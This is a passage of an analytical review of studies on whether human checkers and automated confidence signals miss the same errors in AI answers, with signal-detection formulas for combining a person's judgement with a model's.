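Exams measure how hard a question is for people more directly, by the share of students who answer it correctly. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2024) used 451 questions from a university course in biopsychology. The questions were unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each question had three options, and an average of 268 students took each of the eight exams. The researchers gave every question to four models with the options in all six orders,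 then averaged the probability of each answer across the orders.

The share of students who chose an option correlated with the probability the model gave it, but the correlation was always below 0.5. It was lower for the weakest and the strongest of the four models. It was higher, especially for the two Llama models, when Zotos and colleagues kept only the questions the model had answered correctly. They suspect that confidently wrong answers cause the mismatch but did not test this. Their strongest model answered 89.8% of the questions correctly, leaving only about 46 errors to study.

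*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports a moderate correlation between the probability that models give to each wrong option and the share of students who choose it. Small models matched the students about as well as large ones, although they made more mistakes. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring shared misses, because a reader and an automated signal could both miss an error when the wrong option is one that many students choose and models give a relatively high probability. But a model can give such an option a relatively high probability and still answer correctly, in which case there is no error to miss.

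*Are You Doubtful?* (2024) found that model uncertainty helps predict how difficult questions are in three sets covering factual knowledge and reading comprehension. It also notes that students and teachers are poor at estimating how many test-takers will get a question right.

In a larger study, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models the questions and correct answers from four tests and asked how difficult each question was. They compared the ratings with difficulty levels from trials on real students. The average rank correlation over the four tests was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, most clearly among the stronger models.

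The models rated difficulty after seeing the correct answer, so these correlations don't describe how sure a model is of its own answers. Li and colleagues therefore also had the models take the tests, and treated them as a class of students. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

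A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Fitting this formula to the models' right and wrong answers estimates how difficult each question is for models, which Li and colleagues compared with how difficult it is for students.

| Test | Correlation of students' difficulty with models' ratings, average of 21 models | Correlation of students' difficulty with models' own difficulty | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solve |
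|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| English reading (Cambridge) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that what models find difficult matches what students find difficult even less well than the models' difficulty ratings do. That is true of the better raters, such as GPT-4.1, but the two correlations are almost identical for the average model.

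The medical test resembles the bridge case, in which the person doesn't know the answer and the model is sure. Almost every model correctly answers most of the questions that medical students find hardest, and patients would presumably find them even harder. The mismatch between the model's certainty and the person's does no harm when the model is right. But if the model is equally sure of its few wrong answers, neither its confidence nor the patient's judgment will reveal them.

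These correlations can't show whether that happens, because they include very few wrong answers. GPT-5 answered 92% to 98% of the questions correctly, depending on the test, and made about 207 errors in 4,183 questions overall. A confidence score could follow students' difficulty closely on the other 3,976 questions, be no better than random on the 207, and still have a high overall correlation.

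Li and colleagues checked whether the models gave higher difficulty ratings to questions they got wrong. The AUC averaged 0.56, barely better than guessing, and was 0.67 for GPT-5. A difficulty rating is a poor signal of the model's own errors. The models were rating how hard each question would be for students, so other signals may do much better.

### Questions that people fail and models solve

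Strong models now answer many questions that people get wrong, so the questions that are hard for models can differ widely from those that are hard for people. Sugiura and colleagues collected 3,968 quiz questions. GPT-4o answered 95.0% of them correctly, and people answered 41.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 96.6% when the answer had a Wikipedia entry and 87.3% when it didn't, while people's accuracy was nearly the same, at 41.9% and 40.5%. People could buzz in before hearing the whole question, which lowers their score but shouldn't much affect the comparison between the two types of question.

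Questions on the type of topic that makes GPT-4o err are therefore no harder than usual for people. That might make the errors easier to catch, because they would not cluster on the questions people know least about. But people were wrong or too slow on more than half of the questions of either kind, and a wrong answer about something without a Wikipedia entry may also be harder to check.

In the Dutch word puzzles of *The Shared Word* (2026), models were generally more accurate on the puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, an open-weight model, solved 17.8% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong and 46.8% of those for which all three were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, solved 72.5% of the same 43 puzzles, which leaves about 12 failures, too few to say much about its errors. People who can't solve a puzzle may still recognise the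 solution when they see it, so failing to solve these puzzles doesn't imply failing to check answers to them.

### One model's uncertainty and everyone else's errors

A signal could still be lower on questions that people find hard if the same questions are hard for most solvers. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, using 500 competition math problems from each of two collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. They measured a problem's difficulty as the share of eight models that got it wrong. The rank correlation between this share and difficulty labels derived from people was 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC.

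They then took one model at a time and correlated its signals with the error rate of the other seven models. The correlation was about 0.51 on both collections for semantic entropy, but only 0.24 on HARP and 0.26 on E2H-AMC for the average entropy of the model's token probabilities. The best signal on E2H-AMC was inconsistency across rewordings, the share of answer pairs that disagree when the model gets seven versions of the same problem. Its correlation was 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on E2H-AMC. The correlations stayed positive on only the problems that the model had solved, so these signals carry information about difficulty beyond whether the model is right.

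These numbers don't give the correlation between the signals and human difficulty. If inconsistency were related to human difficulty only through the models' error rate, the correlation would be roughly the product of their correlations with that error rate, or 0.53 × 0.354 = 0.19 on HARP and 0.56 × 0.535 = 0.30 on E2H-AMC. The actual correlation could be much higher or lower, since those two correlations put few limits on it. Bao and colleagues warn against reading their measure as human difficulty.

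Even a perfect measure of a question's difficulty would not identify which answers are wrong. One HARP problem states that √(x + 2) = 2 and asks for (x + 2)². Only one of the eight models, Qwen3-8B, got it wrong. It chose a wrong option on the original wording and the correct option on all seven rewordings, so its inconsistency score was zero, which indicates no uncertainty. A person would catch the error in seconds by squaring both sides to get x + 2 = 4 and squaring again to get 16. A signal that compared the displayed answer with the seven others would also catch it, because all seven differ from it.

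## What happens when people and machines judge the same items

Exam results show which questions people find hard to answer. But to learn whether people and an automated signal miss the same errors, both have to judge the same finished answers. Few experiments have done this. In the most detailed one on chatbot text, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected verdicts from people and an AI judge on 1,918 sentences.

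### Sending the AI judge's doubtful verdicts to people

The sentences came from replies that Google's Gemini chatbot, then named Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In the first round, 475 people from an online participant pool researched the sentences without AI help, and each sentence received 5.5 usable ratings on average. Individual raters agreed with the reference label 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict agreed 80.6% of the time. An appendix gives the majority's accuracy in this round as 84.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

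The AI judge, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on human-written fact-checks, was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Its confidence measures how often its repeated runs agreed on a sentence, not how sure the chatbot was when it wrote the sentence. If Bard guessed a date and the first web page the judge found gave the same date, the judge could accept it in every run. The results below therefore apply to AI judges and may not hold for token probability, sampling consistency or probes on the answering model.

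The judge always chose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", so its confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1. Jain and colleagues kept its verdict when the confidence was above 0.62 and used the human raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. The paper gives the accuracies for those 280 and for the whole set, and the middle row follows by subtraction.

| Judge's confidence | Sentences | AI judge right | Majority of people right |
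|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Routing raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small, about 30 sentences, because people were only 11 points more accurate than the judge on 280 items. Routing helped because the judge's accuracy dropped by about 32 points between the two groups of sentences, while people's dropped by only about 11. If both had dropped by the same amount, the judge would have stayed more accurate on both groups.

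The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the 89.3% is probably slightly too high. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing the threshold. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI judge alone, so the finding doesn't depend on that exact value.

### Mistakes that routing never shows to a person

The AI judge made about 236 mistakes on the 1,918 sentences. About 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people, and the other 125 or so were above the threshold. Routing can't correct those, because the system accepts the judge's verdict on sentences above the threshold.

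About 205 mistakes remained after routing. The judge made 125 of them on sentences where it was confident, and people made the other 80. Even if people had made no mistakes on the 280 sentences, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. In the best version of the experiment, which reached 91.3% accuracy, about three-quarters of the remaining mistakes were above the threshold.

Raising the threshold would send more of the judge's mistakes to people, but also many more of its correct verdicts. On the sentences above 0.62, people were right about 82% of the time (87% if the appendix's figure is correct) and the judge about 92%, so handing them all to people would make the result less accurate.

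Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many of the judge's 125 confident mistakes people also made, which is the number needed to measure shared misses. The researchers' data contain the answer, because the first-round raters judged all 1,918 sentences. People made about 292 mistakes on the sentences above the threshold, so from these totals alone, they could have shared all of the judge's 125 or none of them.

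If the mistakes were unrelated, people would have shared about 22 of the 125 and corrected the other 103, but they would also have overturned about 270 correct verdicts. The AI judge would then be right in nearly three out of four disagreements, and someone who looked only at the disagreements couldn't tell which ones. So a low overlap between a person's mistakes and a machine's doesn't automatically lead to better decisions.

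These counts also mix misses with false alarms. Jain and colleagues report only total accuracy, so readers can't tell how many of the 125 were misses. If most were false alarms, the judge confidently accepted few wrong sentences, and the danger to users would be much smaller than if all 125 were misses.

### Whether people go wrong on the same sentences as the judge

A later round of the experiment gives a direct but limited measure of dependence. New raters researched the low-confidence sentences, again without help. Individually, they were right 71.3% of the time on sentences the AI judge had rated correctly and 61.5% of the time on those it had rated wrongly. The first figure happens to equal the majority's accuracy on all 280 sentences in the first round. The new raters' overall individual accuracy was 67.3%. One caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but only 67.3% matches the average of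 the two rates, weighted by how many sentences the judge rated correctly and wrongly.

The judge was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences. If its mistakes and a rater's were unrelated, a typical rater would get about 36 of those 111 wrong. The actual rate implies about 43. The correlation between their mistakes is about 0.10, compared with 0.47 in the earlier invented example of 200 errors. On this evidence, people and the judge fail on the same sentences only slightly more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated.

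Jain and colleagues read the gap as a sign that the sentences the judge got wrong were also harder for people. That seems likely, though any sentence the fact-checkers mislabelled would also count against both the judge and the people. The paper reports no significance test for the gap itself.

Effort may explain part of the 10-point gap. In a further experiment, the researchers promised raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted raters with the bonus were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the judge got wrong, compared with about 61.5% without it. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 68.9%, which implies that they were right on about 70% of the sentences that the judge got right. The gap shrank to about 3 points.

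The statistical evidence for the bonus effect is weak (p = 0.049), and the bonus raters were a different group of people. If the effect is real, some sentences that mislead the AI judge only look hard because a casual search turns up the same misleading page, and someone who keeps looking can still get them right.

Another reason not to generalise from the correlation of 0.10 is that the judge's runs were nearly evenly split on all 280 sentences. Many of its mistakes there were close to random, so they should correlate little with people's mistakes. The 125 confident mistakes had causes that repeated from run to run, such as a bad source or an ambiguous claim, which could easily mislead a person too. The correlation among those could be much higher, and it is the one that matters for shared misses.

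### How showing the AI's verdict ties the two together

So far each rater worked alone. In practice, people who check a chatbot's answers may see an automated verdict first, and Jain and colleagues tested what that does. They divided a pool of raters into ten separate groups with an average of 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI judge's output next to the sentence:

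- its search results
- its evidence, meaning quotations that it selected from those pages (always shown together with the search results)
- its reasoning about each factual claim
- its verdict
- its confidence, as a word and a percentage

The display warned raters in several places that the information could mislead them. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the ten groups. The last column and the 45% figure are calculated from the reported accuracies.

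| What raters saw | Right where the AI judge was right | Right where the AI judge was wrong | Correlation of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.10 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 0.17 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 0.44 |

Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right much more often when the judge was right, but did worse than chance when it was wrong. They made the judge's mistake on about 61 of its 111 wrong verdicts, up from 43 without help. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, not significantly better than the unassisted 67.3%, but the assistance changed which sentences they got wrong and made their verdicts less independent of the judge's.

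The same harm appeared when raters also saw the confidence score, and when they saw only the verdict and the confidence score. Raters who saw only the verdict also did worse on the judge's mistakes, but that drop was not statistically significant. Showing the confidence score didn't prevent the harm, even though every one of these sentences had a score of 62% or less, which might have made raters more careful.

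Evidence without a conclusion was the only kind of help that improved people's overall accuracy, to 73.3%. They made fewer mistakes on sentences the judge got right and no more on sentences it got wrong. The correlation between their errors and the judge's still rose from 0.10 to 0.17, because a larger share of their remaining mistakes overlapped with the judge's. A measure of dependence therefore shouldn't be used alone. Someone deciding whether a display is safe should look at people's accuracy on the sentences the judge gets wrong.

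One group saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This kept the judge's wrong verdicts from misleading raters, but it also withheld the correct ones. The group's accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of the unassisted group. The researchers suspect that raters ignored the text, which was twice as long as in any other version. Search results alone made no difference either.

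A bonus didn't stop raters from relying on the verdict. Among raters with a bonus, those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on the judge's mistakes than those who had no help. Lack of effort therefore seems to be an incomplete explanation for why people defer. A well-written argument with quotations may persuade even someone who is trying hard.

### How much of the gain came from the evidence

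Jain and colleagues then combined routing with the evidence display. 264 raters judged the 280 low-confidence sentences with search results and evidence, and their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of them. With the AI judge deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted people judged the low-confidence sentences.

This comparison overstates the effect of the evidence, because the group of raters had also changed. To get enough ratings per sentence, the researchers opened this round to everyone from the earlier rounds, so many of the 264 raters probably had practice that the first group lacked. The researchers point this out.

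A third wave of experiments supports the suspicion. It used the same pool of raters, now more experienced, and collected an average of 3.6 ratings per sentence. Over the whole set, individual unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing with their majority verdicts gave 90.3%, almost the same as the 90.5% from routing with evidence, so the advantage of evidence had nearly disappeared.

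Seeing the judge's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The more accurate people are on their own, the more they lose by adopting the mistakes of a judge that is right only 60.5% of the time.

Newer work suggests that this isn't limited to fact-checking. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. On average, methods for combining the human and AI verdicts improved little on the better of the two.

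*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. People could therefore have added at most 8.9 percentage points of accuracy, and only if someone had known in advance when to trust them. Because nobody knew this, combining the judgements improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

### Readers against the model's own confidence

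An AI judge is a separate system with its own sources, unlike a signal from the answering model itself. The best available study comparing people with that kind of signal is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. Model confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen option for the multiple-choice questions, and P(True) for trivia.

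Participants saw each question and the model's answer and explanation, but not the confidence score, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They had no list of sources, and the researchers told them not to look anything up for the trivia questions. Between 39 and 42 people took part for each model, and each person judged 40 answers.

| Model and questions | AUC of model confidence | Average AUC of readers |
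|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than guessing and much worse than the signal. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Most of them probably lacked the knowledge to do better. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answers, they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

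The AUCs limit how many misses the two could share. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, each AUC can be converted to a d′. If readers and GPT-3.5's confidence each wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers, readers would miss about 70% of the wrong answers and the signal about 45%. About 32% of the wrong answers would get past both if their misses were unrelated, about 15% if the misses overlapped as little as possible, and about 45% if they overlapped as much as possible.

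The signal catches more errors than readers do in every version of this calculation, but readers could still catch some of the 45% of errors that the signal misses. Steyvers and colleagues don't report whether people's confidence in a particular answer relates to the model's confidence in it, so we can't tell from their paper whether readers do.

A second experiment tested whether a model's wording could convey its confidence to readers. The researchers had the models write explanations that opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence followed the wording closely. When the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's actual confidence, readers' AUC rose to 0.694, 0.652 and 0.689 for the three models. They chose the cut-offs between the three phrases on the same data, which favours the method slightly,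 but other cut-offs gave similar results.

These readers detect errors better, but they probably catch the same ones as the signal. When the model is confidently wrong, the matched wording sounds sure, and people who trust such wording will accept the answer. The matched wording does help readers who have no other information. But if readers are meant to catch what the signal missed, it is closer to the verdict display in the DeepMind experiment. In all three cases the readers' AUC also stayed below that of the model's own confidence, so there's no sign that they added much of their own.

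Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with them. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty.

### Real and generated photographs

In their study of legal evidence, Tan and colleagues asked people and four AI models which photographs were real and which were AI-generated, a task that needs no research. The 136 participants had no forensic training, and each judged 20 images, half of them real.

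Correctness correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, but at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, even though the models came from three different companies. Adding a second model would therefore catch few additional fakes, while adding a person would catch more.

In the published figures, most of the models and most people were both wrong on 15.2% of images. Only the model majority was wrong on 18.8%, and only the human majority on 10.4%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both majorities would have been wrong on about 8.7%.

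No model called a real photograph fake, so every image the models got wrong was a fake they accepted. The 15.2% are therefore shared misses in the strict sense, which are rare in published data. People accepted about 45% of the fakes that the models missed and at most about 23% of the fakes that the models caught, assuming that the percentages refer to the 999 images with verdicts from both sides. The true second figure is lower, because the 23% also counts an unknown number of real photographs that people called fake.

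The contrast between 0.3 and 0.75 should be read with caution, however. Every model judged every image, but people gave only 1,308 definite verdicts on the 1,200 fakes, about 1.1 per fake, and some fakes got none. For most of the rest, the "majority" is the opinion of one or two people, and one person's mistakes weaken any correlation. The study doesn't report how well people's verdicts correlate with each other, so we can't tell how much of the gap between people and models is real and how much is noise.

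Some of the difference between people's and models' judgments is real. Many participants explained their verdicts using everyday experience, which the models almost never did. One generated image showed burnt toast on a plate next to freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models called it real with high confidence. But participants also called 51.3% of the real receipts and lists fake, often because creases and crooked printing looked wrong to them.

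Routing by stated confidence worked for the DeepMind judge but would have failed here, because the most confident verdicts were the worst. GPT-5.1 was right on 65% of the images when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but on only 29% when it rated it 7. The test set exaggerates the problem, because six-sevenths of its images were fake and the models' typical mistake was to call a fake real. If most of the images had been genuine photographs, many of those confident verdicts would have been right. Routing therefore depends on a confidence score that tracks accuracy on the items people actually encounter.

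Images are also only an analogy for model answers. People who look at a photograph search for visual flaws, while people who read a false date usually see nothing wrong with the sentence. The four models judged images that other systems had made, so the study measured the confidence of AI judges and did not test signals from inside the generator.

### Counts of shared mistakes

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) also gives complete joint counts, but for a different kind of judgement. A pair of fine-tuned models and a majority vote of 48 experts judged 89 management pitches. Both were right on 24, only the models were right on 32, only the experts were right on 13, and both were wrong on 20. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 19.

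The table puts the three sets of counts on the same scale.

| Items | Both wrong | Both wrong if unrelated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 low-confidence sentences, single raters (Jain and colleagues) | 15.2% | 12.9% | 0.10 |
| Real and generated images (Tan and colleagues) | 15.2% | 8.7% | 0.31 |
| 89 management pitches (*LLMs learn scientific taste*) | 22.5% | 21.7% | 0.03 |

The correlations are all positive and well below those between similar AI models. With 89 items, the correlation for the pitches could easily be 0.2 higher or lower. The pitches also show that a low correlation guarantees little. The models, the experts, or both were right on 77.5% of them, but the paper presents this as an upper bound that someone could reach only by knowing which to believe each time.

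None of the three compares people with a signal from the model that wrote the answer. As of October 2026, arXiv appears to hold no study that takes one set of wrong answers and tabulates which ones people miss against which ones token probability, sampling consistency or a probe misses. Such tables exist for pairs of automated signals. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), semantic entropy was zero for between 39% and 99% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, because all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Between 21% and 56% of these zero-entropy answers also had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer, so neither signal flagged them.

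The gap extends to medicine, where people already check AI output as part of their work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit of the errors that clinicians and language models make on the same cases. Its authors know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires reporting how much these errors overlap. They caution against assuming that the errors are independent, because in breast-cancer screening, lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI.

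The data for a first table on text may already be public, because Steyvers and colleagues posted their participants' judgements and the models' outputs online. The data include roughly 450 wrong answers from the three models, each with the answering model's confidence score and probability estimates from about five readers. Someone could choose a threshold for each measure and count the wrong answers that fall above both. The total would not describe ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions from every level of model confidence, and models are confident far more often in ordinary use. Someone could correct for that by counting separately at each level and weighting the levels by how common they are in the full question sets.

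## When two imperfect judges beat the better one

Few experiments count the wrong answers that get past both a person and an automated signal. We can still calculate how much a second judge could help if we know how well each judge separates right answers from wrong ones and how closely their mistakes are related. The gap between the judges' skill matters as much as the overlap in their mistakes.

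### Two noisy scores

Signal-detection theory, which d′ comes from, assumes that a judge gives each answer a noisy score. As before, the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and we measure scores in units of that width. Let d₁ be the stronger judge's d′ and d₂ the weaker judge's.

Noise is anything that changes a judge's score among equally true answers. For example, a reader may find a false date more believable in a smooth, familiar-sounding sentence, and a model may also give it a higher probability there. Both scores then rise for a reason unrelated to the truth. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two judges' noise among equally true answers.

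ρ describes graded scores, so it is usually larger than the correlation between accept-or-flag verdicts, which discard detail. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the correlation between the person's misses and the signal's was 0.47. Bell-curve scores would need a ρ of about 0.68 to produce that table.

### The best combined score

Suppose first that the two judges' noise is unrelated. We add their scores with weights w₁ and w₂. Correct and wrong answers now differ by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ on average, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √(w₁² + w₂²). The d′ of the sum is the first quantity divided by the second. It is largest when each judge's weight is proportional to that judge's d′, which gives

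d′² = d₁² + d₂²

If the noise is related, we can first remove the part of the weaker judge's score that the stronger judge's score already predicts. Call the scores x₁ and x₂. The remainder, x₂ − ρx₁, has noise that is uncorrelated with x₁ and has a variance of 1 − ρ². Correct and wrong answers differ by d₂ − ρd₁ on this remainder. We now have two scores with unrelated noise, so their squared d′ values add:

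d′² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

Multiplying this out gives the usual form of the equation:

d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

The best weights are proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ for the stronger judge and d₂ − ρd₁ for the weaker one.

The second term in the first version is what the weaker judge adds. It is never negative, so the best combination is never worse than the stronger judge alone. The term is zero when ρ = d₂ / d₁. The weaker judge's score then behaves like the stronger judge's score, shrunk and mixed with random noise, so it contains no new information about the truth.

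### A weak reader and a stronger signal

In the 2024 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read GPT-3.5's answers had an average AUC of 0.589, and the model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.751. For bell curves of equal width, Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give the conversion

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The readers' d′ is therefore 0.318 and the model's is 0.958. If their noise is unrelated, the best combination has a d′ of √(0.318² + 0.958²) = 1.009, which is an AUC of only 0.762. At a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of correct answers, the combination would catch about 113 of 200 wrong answers, compared with 109 for the model's confidence alone.

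The gain disappears when ρ is 0.318 / 0.958, or about 0.33. The table shows the AUC of the best combination at different values of ρ, both for these two judges and for two judges who each have the model's AUC of 0.751.

| ρ | Reader and model confidence | Two judges with AUC 0.751 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.831 |
| 0.2 | 0.753 | 0.809 |
| 0.33 | 0.751 | 0.797 |
| 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.783 |
| 0.7 | 0.777 | 0.769 |
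| 0.9 | 0.867 | 0.756 |

For two equal judges, the equation simplifies to d′² = 2d² / (1 + ρ), where d is each judge's own d′. Their gain shrinks as ρ rises but reaches zero only at ρ = 1. Even at ρ = 0.5, two equal judges gain more than the reader and the model do when their noise is unrelated.

### Why the gain comes back

The rise in the second column above 0.33 looks strange, because closer agreement in noise should make a second judge less useful. An older equation for groups of any size helps to explain it. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, worked out the best detection performance a group can achieve from its size, its members' d′ values and the correlation between them. For two judges, their equation, as Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, sets it out, becomes

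d′² = (d₁ + d₂)² / (2(1 + ρ)) + (d₁ − d₂)² / (2(1 − ρ))

This equals the formula above. The first term is the information in the sum of the two scores, and the second is the information in their difference. As ρ approaches 1, the shared noise cancels out of the difference, leaving the gap in skill. Judges of equal skill have no gap, so the second term adds nothing. For the reader and the model at ρ = 0.7, the sum contributes 0.48 to d′² and the difference contributes 0.68.

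Using this information means giving the reader's rating a negative weight. At ρ = 0.7, the best score is the model's confidence minus about half of the reader's rating, with each measured in units of its own spread. Suppose that smooth writing raises both scores and the reader responds to little else, so the reader's rating mostly measures smoothness. If the reader finds an answer very convincing but the model's confidence is only average, that confidence is low for such a smooth answer, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

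The second gain therefore depends on knowing ρ fairly precisely. If someone chooses the weights for ρ = 0.7 and the true value is 0.2, the combined AUC falls to 0.712, below the 0.751 for the model's confidence alone. With those weights, the combination beats the model's confidence only if the true ρ is above about 0.55. A correlation of 0.60 measured on 200 wrong answers has a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.68, and the true value can change when people start asking different questions.

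Wrongly assuming that ρ is zero also causes harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies a person with "correlation neglect", who treats her own evidence and an AI's as independent and so counts the overlap twice. In this example, weights chosen for uncorrelated noise make the combination worse than the model's confidence alone once ρ exceeds about 0.18. At ρ = 0.33, the combination's AUC would be 0.743.

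A cautious rule gives up the second gain. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tests such a rule in simulated investment decisions. The rule falls back on the expert's judgment alone as ρ becomes large. With ρ fixed at 0.8, its estimate beat the expert's only when the expert's information was noisier than the AI's. If a signal is much better than the reader, the equivalent cautious choice would be to use the signal alone.

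### Tests of the ideal group

Hays, a student of Sorkin's, compared real groups with the ideal group. Eight university students saw nine gauges for about a third of a second and had to say which of two overlapping bell curves the readings came from. They did this alone and then in groups of different sizes, with each member at a separate screen. Hays controlled the correlation between members by showing some of them the same readings.

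Group performance rose with the number of members and fell with the correlation between them, as the model predicts. Pairs came fairly close to the ideal, but larger groups fell further short. When some members had more reliable displays, the group gave their opinions more weight. Sorkin, Hays and West published a fuller analysis in 2001.

The correlations in Hays's experiment were 0 and 0.25, which are too low to test the second gain. Hays also says that ideal performance falls as correlation rises. That is always true of equal judges, but for unequal pairs it is true only up to the turning point. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) state in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* that, for a person and a machine classifier, more correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while ρ is below the ratio of the weaker judge's skill to the stronger's.

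### Flagging when either objects, or only when both do

Most people who check a chatbot's answers won't calculate weights. A simpler rule is to count an answer as flagged if either judge flags it. In the earlier example, the person missed 80 of the 200 wrong answers and the signal missed 70. Both missed 50 of the wrong answers, so this rule catches the other 150. Suppose each judge now wrongly flags 10% of the 800 correct answers, fewer than before, and these false alarms are independent. The rule then flags 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the correct answers, or 152.

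The opposite rule flags an answer only if both judges flag it. It catches the 100 wrong answers that both flagged and wrongly flags only 1% of the correct ones. The last column shows how well the signal would do alone if its threshold were set to match each rule's false alarm rate, assuming its scores follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Wrong answers caught (of 200) | Correct answers flagged (of 800) | Caught by the signal alone at the same false alarms |
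|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 120 | 80 | 130 |
| Signal alone | 130 | 80 | 130 |
| Flag if either objects | 150 | 152 | 157 |
| Flag only if both object | 100 | 8 | 51 |

Making the signal stricter works better than flagging an output whenever either the person or the signal flags it. That rule catches 20 more errors than the original signal, but a stricter signal would catch 157 errors with the same number of false alarms as the rule and without any work from the person. The rule falls short because the person and the signal miss too many of the same errors. If their misses were unrelated, they would share 28 and the rule would catch 172 errors.

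Flagging an answer only when both the person and the signal object works much better than using the signal alone, because they flag many of the same wrong answers but rarely the same correct one. This advantage depends on their false alarms being unrelated. If the false alarms correlated at 0.47, as the misses do, they would both flag the same 42 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, while the signal alone could catch 104 errors with 42 false alarms. Flagging when either objects would raise 118 false alarms and catch 150 errors, compared with 147 for the signal alone, so neither rule would be worth much of the person's time.

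*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) places both rules in a family of rules that keep any verdict the person and the AI agree on. No rule in this family can catch an error that both judges miss, but a rule based on scores can catch some of these errors by flagging answers that both judges only barely accept.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyses another procedure in this family, in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the signal. In the example, the first person is right on 840 of the 1,000 answers and the signal on 850. They are both right on 748 and disagree on 194. If the second person is right on 84% of those disagreements, the procedure is right on about 911 answers. But if the second person makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, they always side with the first person, and the procedure is right on only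 840. The paper finds that the procedure could beat both the machine and a majority vote of people when all of them were better than chance and the machine was slightly more accurate than the people.

When the AI is clearly better, people may not need to settle disagreements so carefully. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who see the AI's verdict and choose whether to adopt it. Even those who were poor at telling good advice from bad could do better than the tree if they accepted advice freely, because the AI was right often enough to make up for its occasional mistakes.

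### How simple rules compare with the best weights

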